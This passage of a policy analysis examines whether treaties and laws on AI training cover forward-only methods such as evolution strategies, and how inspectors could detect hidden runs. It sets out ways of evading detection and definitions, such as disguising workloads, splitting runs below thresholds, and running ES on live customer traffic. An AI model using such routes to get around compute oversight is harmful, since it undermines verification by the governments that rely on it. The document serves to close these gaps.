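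| Experiment | Training in the tests | Main result | Forward-only training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* | Ordinary training and LoRA on nine types of GPU, with models of up to 70 billion weights | 98.2 per cent accuracy in telling training from other work | None listed |
| *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* | Full fine-tuning, LoRA and gradient accumulation, with 17 models | 97 per cent accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work | None |
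| Kimpson | Full fine-tuning and LoRA, with one model of 168 million weights | Flagged at least 99.9 per cent of five-second windows of training | None |

The first two experiments trained classifiers on labelled examples, so their accuracy applies to the kinds of training in those examples. Even with backpropagation, when the operator used the most effective disguise and the classifier had no examples of it, detection fell to 43 per cent in the telemetry experiment and to between 48 and 88 per cent in the probe experiment. A forward-only run would differ from the examples more fundamentally, because it has no backward pass.

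The telemetry experiment relies partly on the extra energy of the backward pass, which forward-only training doesn't have. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* includes "forward-only execution", but this means running an image network without the backward pass or the weight update. The network learns nothing, so the paper correctly counts this as non-training. A separate analysis covered 286 non-training configurations, including forward-only execution, and 101 of them had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic in the same range as training. An inspector therefore can't identify training from that ratio alone, whichever training method the operator uses.

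The weight update is a more promising signal. In the probe recordings, the dip in power at the update distinguished training more than any other feature did, and *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* describes an extra rule for detecting that dip. The rule doesn't depend on a backward pass, and it raised detection of the hardest disguise to at least 98 per cent. MeZO goes through all the weights four times per update, which might well produce similar dips. EGGROLL's update is mainly a matrix multiplication, and nobody has measured its side-channel signal.

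Every training recording in that experiment lasted five seconds and contained at least one complete update, but in its longest runs LOO-ROLL made an update only about every 200 seconds. A randomly timed five-second recording would catch a short update only about once in 40 attempts, so an inspector would need to record continuously.

### Checking for anything undeclared

Kimpson took the opposite approach, using a detector that flagged anything that looked different from declared work. The detector learned only from recordings of an idle GPU, a model reading prompts (prefill) and a model generating tokens (decode). Kimpson then hid 188 complete episodes of training, each lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, within declared inference. The detector found them all, typically after 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

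The detector needs no examples of training, so in principle it doesn't depend on backward passes. When Kimpson left prefill out of the recordings in one check, the detector flagged all of it as undeclared. Prefill consists entirely of forward passes, so the detector can react to an unfamiliar pattern of them.

But when the recordings included prefill, the detector flagged only 1 of 170 windows. MeZO's forward passes over training examples resemble prefill, and ES runs that generate answers resemble decode. If the operator has legitimately declared both prefill and decode, the run may differ from inference almost only in its noise and weight updates. The margin was already thin for backpropagation. The hidden run that most resembled inference had a lowest score of 0.658, and Kimpson's uncertainty range for the alarm threshold extended up to 0.641. A forward-only run would probably score even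 closer to inference.

Kimpson recommends testing a detector on known training that resembles the declared work as closely as the hidden training would. For forward-only methods, the inspector would need to test it on actual forward-only runs, because a detector that catches ordinary fine-tuning could still miss them. The inspector must also control how the recordings of permitted work are made, since faulty recordings can cause the detector to miss hidden training.

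An alarm doesn't prove that the operator trained anything. The detector flagged every window of a run that computed updates and discarded them, and it was in alarm almost constantly during undeclared non-AI work. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation before any finding of guilt. The false-alarm rate on a busy server is also uncertain, because the test day included less than half an hour of declared token generation.

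*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) considers cases where an inspector can trust neither the computer nor its built-in readings. Delays in calculations and memory access can still show that a GPU is busy. Forward-only training and inference would both register as use, so these delays are better evidence against a claim that a chip is idle than against a claim that it is serving customers.

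### Re-running declared work

An inspector can also check what a chip computed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, distinguish checking that declared work happened as claimed from checking that no undeclared work took place. Their proposals include taking records from the chips, intercepting traffic between them, and re-running samples of the declared work on trusted computers. Most of this technology still needs to be developed or tested.

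An inspector can check a claim that a cluster is serving a particular model by re-running a sample of the cluster's inputs on that model and comparing the outputs. This test doesn't rely on backward passes. In a forward-only run, altered copies of the model produce the outputs, and the training works only because those copies get different scores. If the alterations are large enough to change the text or the recorded probabilities, the outputs won't match the declared model's. After some updates, even the unaltered copy will differ from the declared model.

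Small differences are harder to interpret, because the same model can give slightly different numbers on different machines. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to control this variation in inference. The variation would also make it harder to check an openly declared forward-only run. With a step size of 0.001, a discrepancy of 0.0001 between two losses changes the calculated slope by 0.05. Integer models such as EGG would be easier to check, since adding integers gives the same result in any order.

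Comparing the weights directly avoids much of this difficulty. Scher and Thiergart describe secure processors that could save snapshots of a chip's memory and compare them with the declared work. A model's weights stay the same from one batch to the next in ordinary use, but training the model in place has to change them. The comparison would detect an unexplained change whether or not it came from backpropagation. Operators replace models and load LoRA files for legitimate reasons, so they would have to declare those changes. The snapshots must also come from hardware that the operator can't tamper with.

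Intercepted traffic could help in a similar way if the inspector examines its content. The scores in an ES run aren't part of an ordinary inference service, but they take up so little data that a tap measuring only traffic volume would miss them. Baker and colleagues list the harder task, verifying from the traffic that a cluster ran only its declared work, as an open research problem.

The inspector can then add up the verified work and see whether enough chip-hours remain for a violation. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting, and it applies equally to forward-only runs. Its weakness is the margin of error. If inspectors could account for 95 per cent of a month's work on 10,000 chips, 360,000 chip-hours would remain unexplained. The largest known ES run used at most about 3,100. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for several months,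 so the proposals would not cover runs of this size even if the developer used backpropagation.

### Rules about training code and training history

Baker and colleagues also leave open how to detect code and data designed to make a re-run look honest. One possible response is to require all declared training code to follow the structure of gradient descent: take a batch, compute the gradient of a stated loss, and pass it to a known optimizer. This rule depends on backpropagation, but it would still apply to an openly declared forward-only run, which would violate it.

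An inspector could confirm that a run was forward-only by recomputing one of its updates with backpropagation and comparing the two. With one random direction, a forward-only estimate for a large model is almost perpendicular to the true gradient, a difference too large for ordinary rounding errors to explain. A looser rule that accepted any repeated update designed to reduce a loss would accept the forward-only run as normal training. Neither rule would reveal training code that the operator had not declared.

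The inspector could also require every deployed model to have a declared training history from known weights to the weights in use. This matches Baker and colleagues' aim of verifying that developers trained their models as claimed. O'Gara and colleagues likewise propose secure reports of the compute, data and training techniques behind a model. If someone had fine-tuned the model by forward passes without declaring it, its weights would not match those at the end of the declared history. The inspector would know that the model had changed, though not necessarily how.

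An honest forward-only developer could meet this requirement quite easily because, as with MeZO, a small record is enough to rebuild the model. The scores from EGGROLL's Countdown run take up about 2.5 MB at four bytes each, and an inspector could check them by re-running a sample of the forward passes. However, the history requirement works only for models the inspector can examine. If an operator trained a model in secret and kept it off the monitored chips, it would have no declared history, and no inspector would ask for one.

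## Which laws and treaty drafts would cover these methods?

The EU's AI Act, the frontier AI laws of California and New York, and a detailed treaty draft all cover forward-only training in principle, because none of them limits training to one algorithm. However, the EU's definition of compute may not include integer arithmetic, and the known runs using evolution strategies (ES) are too small to reach any of the texts' thresholds on their own. A rule based on backward passes would miss ES and zeroth-order optimization, and a rule based on gradient-based optimization would leave room for dispute over whether it covered them.

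### Four wordings compared

A drafter could define training as computation that runs backward passes to update weights, as gradient-based optimization, or as any process that optimizes a model's parameters. Another option is to regulate training by any method above a certain amount of compute. In the table, "probably" marks cases where one reading is better but a lawyer could reasonably argue for the other.

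| Method | "Backward passes" | "Gradient-based optimization" | "Any process that optimizes parameters" | Compute threshold that names no algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, for comparison | Covered | Covered | Covered | Counts |
| Zeroth-order optimization | Missed | Probably covered | Covered | Counts |
| Evolution strategies | Missed | Disputed | Covered | Counts |
| Forward gradient | Missed | Covered | Covered | Counts |
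| Forward-forward algorithm | Probably missed | Covered | Covered | Counts |
| A separate loss for each block of layers | Probably covered | Covered | Covered | Counts |
| A separate loss for each layer | Disputed | Covered | Covered | Counts |
| Feedback alignment | Disputed | Disputed | Covered | Counts |
| Direct feedback alignment | Probably missed | Disputed | Covered | Counts |
| Target propagation, predictive coding, equilibrium propagation | Probably missed | Probably covered | Covered | Counts |
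| Hebbian rules | Missed | Missed | Disputed | Counts |

The compute threshold still counts only compute used for training, so a developer could try to argue that ES isn't training. That argument would be weak, because ES changes a model's weights to make it better at a task, and researchers describe this with the usual terms for training. For example, Malladi and colleagues put "fine-tuning" in the title of the MeZO paper.

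Hebbian rules are the only difficult case for the phrase "any process that optimizes parameters". They change parameters without measuring whether the model is improving, so a developer could argue that they don't optimize anything. An inspector could answer that the developer runs the process to get a better model. This dispute matters little for now, because no Hebbian rule has trained a competitive language model.

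### Is an estimated gradient "gradient-based"?

The best argument for covering zeroth-order methods is that ordinary training also uses estimated gradients. Backpropagation computes the exact gradient for a batch of examples, but the batch is a random sample, so the result is an estimate of the gradient over all the data. If estimates didn't count, "gradient-based" would exclude stochastic gradient descent, which developers use every day. The two-point estimate is also correct on average for small steps, and the title of Spall's 1992 paper describes it as a "gradient approximation".

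The argument against coverage is that specialists often contrast gradient-based methods with gradient-free ones, and Nesterov and Spokoiny's paper on estimates of this kind has "gradient-free" in its title. If a tribunal asked experts for the ordinary meaning, they could therefore disagree. Coverage seems the better reading, because the method works only to the extent that its updates follow the gradient.

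ES is harder to classify because it follows the slope of the average reward over many altered copies of the model, not the slope of the reward itself. GRPO similarly estimates the gradient of the average reward over many sampled answers, so if that makes GRPO gradient-based, ES should count as gradient-based too. But GRPO also computes exact derivatives of the model's token probabilities, while ES computes no derivatives.

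A developer using EGGROLL could also argue that the treaty doesn't cover the run, because EGGROLL's average update may not be the gradient of any function unless the noise is very small. Whether the treaty applied could then depend on the run's noise level, which the developer can change at any time.

### Forward-mode derivatives and short backward passes

Forward gradients use the same chain rule as backpropagation, so one might argue that they are the same thing. In the two-weight network from the first section, the slope for w₁ is the product of the input (2), the weight above it (3) and the slope of the loss at the output (−4). Backpropagation multiplies these starting from the output (−4 × 3 × 2), while forward-mode differentiation starts from the input (2 × 3 × −4), and both give −24.

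Forward-mode differentiation differs from backpropagation only in the order in which it applies the chain rule, but the word "backward" refers to backpropagation's order. In forward mode, no error signal travels from the output to an earlier layer, so a rule about backward passes would cover it only if the word "backward" were ignored. A rule about gradient-based optimization would clearly cover it, because the method computes an exact derivative of the loss and uses it to update the weights.

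It is less clear whether a gradient that stays within one block of layers counts as a backward pass, but common practice suggests that it does. Developers often freeze the early layers of a model and fine-tune only the last few, so the error travels back through only those layers, and they still call this backpropagation. A network split into two blocks does the same calculation in each block, starting from that block's own loss.

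The opposing argument is that a backward pass starts at the model's output, whereas a block in the middle usually gets its loss from a small added classifier. If the treaty covered only training that uses a backward pass through the whole network, a developer could avoid it by splitting the network in two. In the image experiment by Wu and colleagues, this split lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points compared with a single block.

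The case for coverage gets weaker as the blocks get shorter. A single transformer layer contains several matrix multiplications in a row, so a gradient within it travels back through a few steps. In the forward-forward algorithm, each layer has only one set of weights, so nothing has to travel back. The term "backward pass" doesn't specify how many steps are enough to count as one.

Feedback alignment sends an error back through every layer, but the error is not the derivative of the loss because it passes through fixed random connections. A treaty test would catch this method if it covered any error signal sent backwards, but not if it covered only derivatives. This is a minor problem because feedback alignment performs poorly on ImageNet.

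### The draft treaty

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a complete treaty text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would ban the development of artificial superintelligence. It would also set up an agency, the ISIA, to monitor large AI training runs and the chips they need. Its writers offer it as an illustration and note that they are not well versed in international law.

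*Article II* of If Anyone Builds It defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters using "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". This covers ES whether or not it counts as gradient-based, because ES is a search method. Parameters include anything that specifies how information moves through a neural network, so the definition also covers the small set of weights that LoRA adds.

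The limits are in If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*:

| Size of the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report to the agency before starting, with all training code and an estimate of the compute |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

If the agency doesn't respond to a report within 30 days, the developer may go ahead, though the agency can extend this period. Article II counts all training of models that exist when the treaty takes effect as post-training, so the limit of 10²³ would apply to ES runs on today's open models.

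The known ES runs would count as training runs, but they are too small to require reporting. The 14-billion-weight run took roughly 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 4% of the reporting threshold, and the largest run took at most a third of the threshold.

The rules on research could matter more. Article VIII of the draft restricts research that improves the methods used to create frontier models. Article II lists optimizers and training algorithms among these methods and leaves the list open to new ones. Article VIII also restricts research into distributed training and into training methods designed for consumer hardware. Work on EGGROLL or MeZO could easily fall under these restrictions, however little compute it used.

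The definition of a chip cluster also covers forward-only methods fairly well. A cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if their connections exceed 25 gigabits per second, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". ES workers exchange only kilobytes, so they could stay below the bandwidth threshold, but the last condition doesn't require any minimum bandwidth. Under this definition, 32 GPUs in 32 different buildings would still be a cluster if they shared an ES run, although inspectors would have trouble finding them.

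Sixteen H100s fall just outside the rule. At 30 per cent of their peak speed, they could perform 10²² FLOP, 25 times the estimate for the 14-billion-weight run, in about 24 days.

A legal definition is of limited use if inspectors can't recognise what it covers. Article VII lets the agency restrict the bandwidth between chips to separate permitted inference from prohibited training, but this wouldn't stop ES. As a fallback, the same article requires the operator to switch off a site's hardware if the agency can't get enough assurance that it is free of prohibited work. If enforced strictly, this would deal with hidden forward-only training, but the agency might have to shut down ordinary inference services as well.

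### Thresholds in Europe, California and New York

The EU AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, and a model trained with more than that will usually count as general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video.

For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count all compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, they count cumulative compute, which generally means all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The forward passes in an ES run meet both descriptions, since each copy's score helps determine how the weights change.

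The guidelines exclude purely diagnostic work, such as evaluating a model. A developer might claim this exclusion for an ES run, which consists largely of evaluating altered copies of a model. The claim should fail because the run uses the evaluation scores to change the weights.

One of the Commission's formulas would give three times the true number of operations for an ES run, which uses only forward passes. The formula multiplies the number of forward passes by the operations in a forward and a backward pass combined. However, the Commission offers it only for models trained with both kinds of pass, and providers may use any method that stays within the permitted error. They can also multiply the number of chips by the running time, peak speed and average utilization, which works for any algorithm.

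The AI Act's compute count may miss integer arithmetic. Law Insider's *floating-point operation definition* matches the Act's wording and covers operations "involving floating-point numbers". The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their floating-point precision, but it's unclear whether this extends to integers. On a literal reading, training an integer model such as EGG might involve hardly any FLOP.

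A court could reject that reading and hold that the threshold is meant to measure the scale of training. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on other criteria, so a provider couldn't rely on the loophole. EGG is tiny, but Sarkar and colleagues also fine-tuned an integer version of a 7-billion-weight model, so the question applies to larger models too.

California's SB 53 avoids the problem by counting "integer or floating-point operations" rather than backward passes. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. ES could count as any of these three. The law doesn't define training, and its definition of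 a model weight, a number that training adjusts, doesn't specify a training method.

New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition of a frontier model, under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The original version also had a minimum training cost, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both states require developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents, but neither caps training compute.

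| Text | Main thresholds | Does it name an algorithm? | Do integer operations count? | How does it treat later training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | Reports from 10²² FLOP, ban above 10²⁴ | Yes, but it includes all other search and learning methods | Yes | A separate limit of 10²³ |
| EU AI Act and guidelines | 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP | No | Unclear | Adds it to the total for systemic risk |
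| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | No | Yes | Adds it to the total |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 10²⁶ operations | No | Yes | Adds it to the total |

These definitions could change. California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates by January 2027 and every year after that, considering, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the European Commission had not committed to updating the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to.

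The EU's 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, mainly delay the rules for high-risk systems. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gives 10²³ FLOP as the indicative threshold for general-purpose models. It also refers to 2026 guidelines, with conflicting dates in April and July, so the Commission may have issued a newer version of its July 2025 guidelines.

### What each way of counting rewards

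Suppose a treaty caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP and a developer wants to pre-train a model with 8 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens. Backpropagation would take 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the cap. Under the more favourable of the earlier projections, forward-only training would take about 400 times as much:

| What the treaty counts | Backpropagation | Forward-only pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| All training compute | 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP | About 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
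| Only backward passes | 6.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 0 |

A cap on all training compute counts every operation, including those a forward-only method wastes. The run would be 400 times over the limit, so the developer would do far better to use backpropagation and stay within it. Scher and Thiergart also treat a cap on total training compute as the rule to verify, and they don't specify an algorithm.

If only backward passes count, the developer can use any amount of forward-only compute. The run in the table would take about 40,000 H100s for a year and would probably still produce a poor model. No developer would choose this today, but the exemption would give developers a strong reason to improve forward-only methods.

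The incentives are different for reinforcement learning, where ES needs only a quarter of GRPO's arithmetic per generated token. Under a post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP, a developer could generate and train on about 0.9 trillion tokens for a 14-billion-weight model with GRPO, or about 3.6 trillion with ES. A cap on all compute may therefore favour ES in post-training, if ES learns as much from each token as GRPO does. This isn't a loophole, because every operation still counts toward the cap. But a compute cap can allow more improvement as methods become more efficient, whether or not they use backward passes.

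### A model trained by both methods

A developer is more likely to combine the methods than to avoid backpropagation altogether. For example, it could use backpropagation to pre-train a model with 30 billion weights on 5 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10²³ FLOP, and then spend another 2 × 10²³ FLOP improving the model with evolution strategies (ES). At two operations per weight per token, the ES stage would generate about 3.3 trillion tokens.

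| Rule | Result for the ES stage |
|---|---|
| Draft treaty | Banned, because it is twice the post-training limit |
| Draft treaty with a backward-pass test instead | Not a training run, so it needs no report and has no limit |
| EU AI Act | Counts towards a total of 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the systemic-risk threshold |
| California and New York | Counts towards the same total, about 1 per cent of their threshold |

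A backward-pass test would do the most damage in this case, because the developer gets the efficiency of backpropagation up to the cap and can then run as much ES as it can afford. It could use 10²⁵ FLOP in the second stage, more than ten times the compute of pre-training, and still be exempt. Nobody knows how much a model would gain from that much ES, but the exemption would cover the kind of training in which ES has worked best.

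The draft treaty has its own weakness, because its limits apply to each run and Articles II and IV have no rule on whether successive runs count together. The developer could split the ES stage into three runs of about 7 × 10²² FLOP, each below the post-training limit. It would have to report all three, so the agency could object. With more than 20 runs, each could stay below 10²² FLOP and need no report. The agency could reply that the runs form a single computational process. A developer could split a backpropagation stage the same way, so the problem is how the treaty counts compute rather than how it defines training.

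California's wording doesn't have this problem because it adds the operations used in all later modifications to the original total. *SB 1047*, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, did set a separate limit. It would have covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

The EU applies another rule when a different company does the second stage. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the company takes on a provider's obligations if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In the example, the limit is 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so an ES stage of 2 × 10²³ FLOP would be below it. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, it uses a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose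 model.

All of these thresholds would miss a small but useful ES stage such as the 14-billion-weight run, which used less than a two-thousandth of the pre-training compute in this example. A GRPO run of that size would also fall below the thresholds, so a better definition of training wouldn't help.

### Could a treaty's purpose rescue a narrow wording?

If a treaty used a backward-pass test, a government could still argue that a huge training run using evolution strategies (ES) violated the treaty's purpose. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) requires states to interpret a treaty in good faith, according to the ordinary meaning of its terms in their context, which includes the preamble, and "in the light of its object and purpose". The United States never ratified the convention, but international courts treat this rule as customary law, which binds states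 that haven't joined.

The draft treaty's text would strongly support this argument, even if a backward-pass test replaced its definition of a training run. Its preamble expresses alarm that superintelligence would kill everyone, and Article I forbids developing superintelligence "by any means". A state that ran 10²⁵ FLOP of ES to get around the definition would defeat the agreement's purpose and could hardly claim to be acting in good faith.

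International courts have also allowed the meaning of a treaty's words to change over time. An 1858 treaty gave Costa Rica the right to navigate a river for the purposes of commerce. In 2009, the International Court of Justice held that this right included carrying tourists, because "commerce" was a general term whose meaning the parties must have expected to change. The same reasoning could allow a treaty that restricted "training" to cover new training methods.

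But "backward pass" names a specific calculation rather than a general category, and ES doesn't perform that calculation. Purpose can help a court choose between meanings that the words allow, but it can't easily add a meaning they exclude. In 1950, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania blocked the dispute procedure in their peace treaties by refusing to appoint their members of the commissions. The International Court of Justice held that its task was to interpret treaties, not revise them, and refused to repair the procedure by interpretation, even though this left the procedure useless.

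A state could also argue that the negotiators knew about methods without backward passes and chose to leave them out, since ES and MeZO were well known before any such treaty. The negotiating record might confirm this, and the convention allows courts to use that record to confirm a meaning or resolve an ambiguity. One aim in the draft's preamble is to preserve access to the benefits of AI, so a state could say that the parties chose a narrow test to keep ordinary forward computation free of restrictions.

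The draft's procedure for updating technical definitions also supports a narrow reading, because a tribunal has less reason to read a definition broadly if the parties can amend it when technology changes. The agency's director can immediately change some rules for 30 days, including the FLOP thresholds, but not the definition of a training run. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because an ES run would count as zero under any threshold. The director could still tighten the restrictions on research into ES.

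The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 led to such a dispute. The treaty limited missile defences, and its definition listed the interceptor missiles, launchers and radars of the time. The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to discuss limits on future systems based on "other physical principles". In 1985, the Reagan administration claimed that the treaty allowed it to develop and test space-based defences using newer technology, such as lasers. Opponents in the Senate rejected this reading, and the Clinton administration abandoned it in 1993. The treaty's wording made more provision for new technology than a backward-pass test would, but the disagreement still lasted eight years.

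A treaty's purpose is therefore most useful for deciding the disputed cases in the table of wordings. A tribunal could well rely on it to find that training in long blocks involves backward passes, or that ES is gradient-based, but probably not to bring ES under a rule about backward passes. Treaties reach private developers mainly through domestic statutes, and these would be even less flexible because courts in many countries interpret criminal statutes narrowly.

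The draft treaty also has no court to settle the question. Under Article XI, a state that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to respond. If the response doesn't resolve the dispute, it can go to the agency's Executive Council, which has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and normally decides by majority. Whether a generous reading of the treaty's purpose is accepted would then depend on votes as much as on legal argument.

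Article XII allows states to respond to credible evidence of a violation with sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. Under a backward-pass test, one government could see a large ES run as a lawful use of its chips while another saw it as grounds for an attack.

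## How could a drafter close the gap, and at what cost?

A drafter could close the gap by defining training as any change of weights that depends on measured performance, and by counting all the compute used for it, including forward passes. This definition would also cover some harmless work, but most of it uses too little compute to reach a treaty's thresholds. The main exception is a commercial AI service that learns from its users. Inspection is the larger problem, because an inspector would have to find out whether measured performance affects the weights.

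### The case for a narrow test

A backward-pass test has a clear meaning, which is valuable between governments that distrust each other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), similarly uses numerical limits to prevent disputes over what words mean. It cites the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

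Broad wording can cover far more than its drafters want. MIRI's draft defines AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or taking actions. MIRI acknowledges in its commentary that this may be too broad and needs refining so that it doesn't apply to spellcheckers. A broad definition of training could similarly burden people who only compress a finished model or choose between two versions of it.

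A narrow test would also cover frontier pre-training, the training that matters most today, because forward-only methods are still far too inefficient to replace backpropagation there.

Finally, a treaty can reasonably leave out what inspectors can't detect. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground, where they were hard to detect. Nobody has yet shown that an inspector can recognise a forward-only run from a chip's signals, so a ban on such runs might restrain only the countries that meant to comply anyway.

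### What an exemption encourages

After the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union moved their nuclear tests underground and continued them for more than 25 years. The treaty was still useful because underground tests release much less fallout. An exemption for forward-only training would have no such benefit, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when trained with evolution strategies (ES).

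MIRI argues in its draft that if an agreement prohibited only machine learning, researchers might develop new kinds of AI that fall outside the definition. Exempting a training method would create the same incentive. Once a developer reaches the cap on backpropagation, even a method that wastes 99 per cent of its compute becomes worth improving, and money and researchers will move towards it.

How quickly this would matter is uncertain. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If forward-only pre-training improved at that rate while backpropagation didn't improve, the 400-fold gap projected earlier for a model with 8 billion weights would close in about five and a half years. It might take much longer or never happen, because the estimate comes from a field with enormous funding and the gap for forward-only methods seems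 to grow with model size. But MIRI wants its agreement to last for decades if necessary. In reinforcement learning, developers wouldn't have to wait, because ES already comes close to the usual methods.

I think the incentive argument is stronger than the case for a narrow test, as long as a broader rule doesn't stop too much harmless work. The table compares five possible remedies.

| Remedy | Methods it covers | Harmless work it may cover | What an inspector must see |
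|---|---|---|---|
| List more algorithms | Only those on the list | Very little | The training code |
| Define training by its use of measured performance | All except pure Hebbian rules | Some quantization, pruning and merging, choosing among checkpoints, hyperparameter search | Whether losses or scores affect the weights |
| Count all compute used to change weights | Any method that counts as training, above the threshold | Services that learn from users | Records of all forward passes, including those of rejected copies |
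| Register hardware | Any method on a large enough cluster | Every other use of the same chips | The chips and their connections |
| Let a technical body amend definitions | Whatever the body adds | Depends on its decisions | Reports of new methods |

### Listing more algorithms

The simplest repair is to name zeroth-order optimization, ES and forward gradients in the definition. This would cover very little harmless work, but developers could avoid the definition by changing their methods slightly. For example, a program could keep the best altered copy at each step and discard the rest, instead of combining all the copies in proportion to their scores. The developer could then call the method a genetic algorithm and argue that it isn't on the list.

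Describing a whole family of methods makes this harder. The list could include "any method that changes weights according to the losses or rewards of altered copies", which would cover both versions. It would still miss methods based on principles nobody has thought of yet.

MIRI's draft instead allows training runs above 10²² FLOP to use only techniques on an approved whitelist, so a new method is forbidden until the agreement's technical body approves it. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check the code against the whitelist and give written approval before the run could start. The drawback is that developers with harmless new methods would have to wait. The whitelist also applies only to computations that already count as training runs, so it wouldn't cover a method that a narrow definition of training leaves out.

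### A general definition

A drafter could define training without naming an algorithm, as "any process that changes a model's weights and uses a measure of performance, or a derivative of one, to choose the change". This covers backpropagation, which uses the derivative of the loss, as well as ES and zeroth-order methods. It also covers the forward-forward algorithm and local losses if "performance" includes how well a single layer meets its own objective. It would miss a pure Hebbian rule, unless the developer tested the results and kept only the changes that helped.

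The definition would also cover several ordinary ways of adjusting a finished model:

- **Quantization** stores weights with fewer bits, so that the model takes up less memory. Simple rounding measures nothing and falls outside the definition. A program that chooses how to round by testing the model on sample text falls inside it.
- **Pruning** sets unimportant weights to zero. Removing the smallest weights would fall outside, while removing those with the least effect on the loss would fall inside.
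- **Model merging** combines the weights of two or more models. A plain average would fall outside, but trying many mixtures and keeping the best one would fall inside.
- **Choosing among checkpoints** means testing copies saved during training and keeping the best. A lawyer could argue either way about whether this changes the weights.
- **Hyperparameter search** trains a model repeatedly with different settings, such as step sizes. Each trial is already training, and the draft treaty's definition explicitly includes large searches that update parameters.

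Exempting all selection among finished versions would be risky, because a developer could describe every round of ES as choosing a checkpoint. ES also creates many versions of a model and selects among them, and it differs from choosing a checkpoint mainly in how often it repeats the process. Choosing the best of 20 checkpoints conveys at most about 4.3 bits of information (log₂ 20) to the model. An ES run makes such comparisons hundreds of times and creates new versions after each one.

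A compute threshold separates these cases better. The next table gives rough figures for a model with 8 billion weights. The amounts of testing are invented but plausible. A forward pass takes 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token.

| Work | Amount of testing | Compute, FLOP | Share of the 10²² reporting threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization fitted to sample text | 128 passages of 2,048 tokens | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 1/2,400,000 |
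| Pruning | 100 trials of 1 million tokens | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1/6,000 |
| Choosing among checkpoints | 20 checkpoints, 10 million tokens each | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1/3,000 |
| Model merging | 1,000 mixtures, 1 million tokens each | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1/600 |
| Hyperparameter search | 50 training runs of 1 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 1/4 |

Only the hyperparameter search comes near the threshold, and it consists of real training. For a model 100 times larger, all these amounts would be 100 times larger, but the other four would remain below 10²² FLOP.

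If a treaty adds up all the compute ever used on a model, even quantizing a model that has already reached the cap would be a violation. The treaty could avoid this by exempting small changes, up to a fixed total over the model's lifetime. Without that total, a developer could split an evolution strategies run into many small changes, each of them exempt.

### Counting every forward pass

The threshold works only if the treaty counts the forward passes of every altered copy, including those that scored badly, because low scores also help determine the update.

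Commercial services are harder to deal with. Suppose a company uses a model with 100 billion weights to generate 1 trillion tokens a day for customers. That takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP a day, twice the draft treaty's limit for a whole post-training run. If the company sometimes adjusts the weights using customers' ratings, counting the entire service as training would effectively ban those adjustments.

The drafter might therefore count only forward passes made for the purpose of training. But a company could then run ES while serving customers. Each customer would get an answer from a slightly altered copy of the model, so every forward pass would have a legitimate commercial purpose. The customers' ratings would be the scores. EGGROLL can run many altered copies at nearly the speed of ordinary inference, so this would require little extra compute.

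A safer rule would count any forward pass whose score influences a change in weights, even if the answer also served a customer. A company that adjusts its model using one rated answer in a thousand would count only those answers, while one that learns from every answer would count them all and might have to stop. This would significantly restrict ordinary product development, but I can't see a way to avoid that without also exempting evolution strategies run on live traffic.

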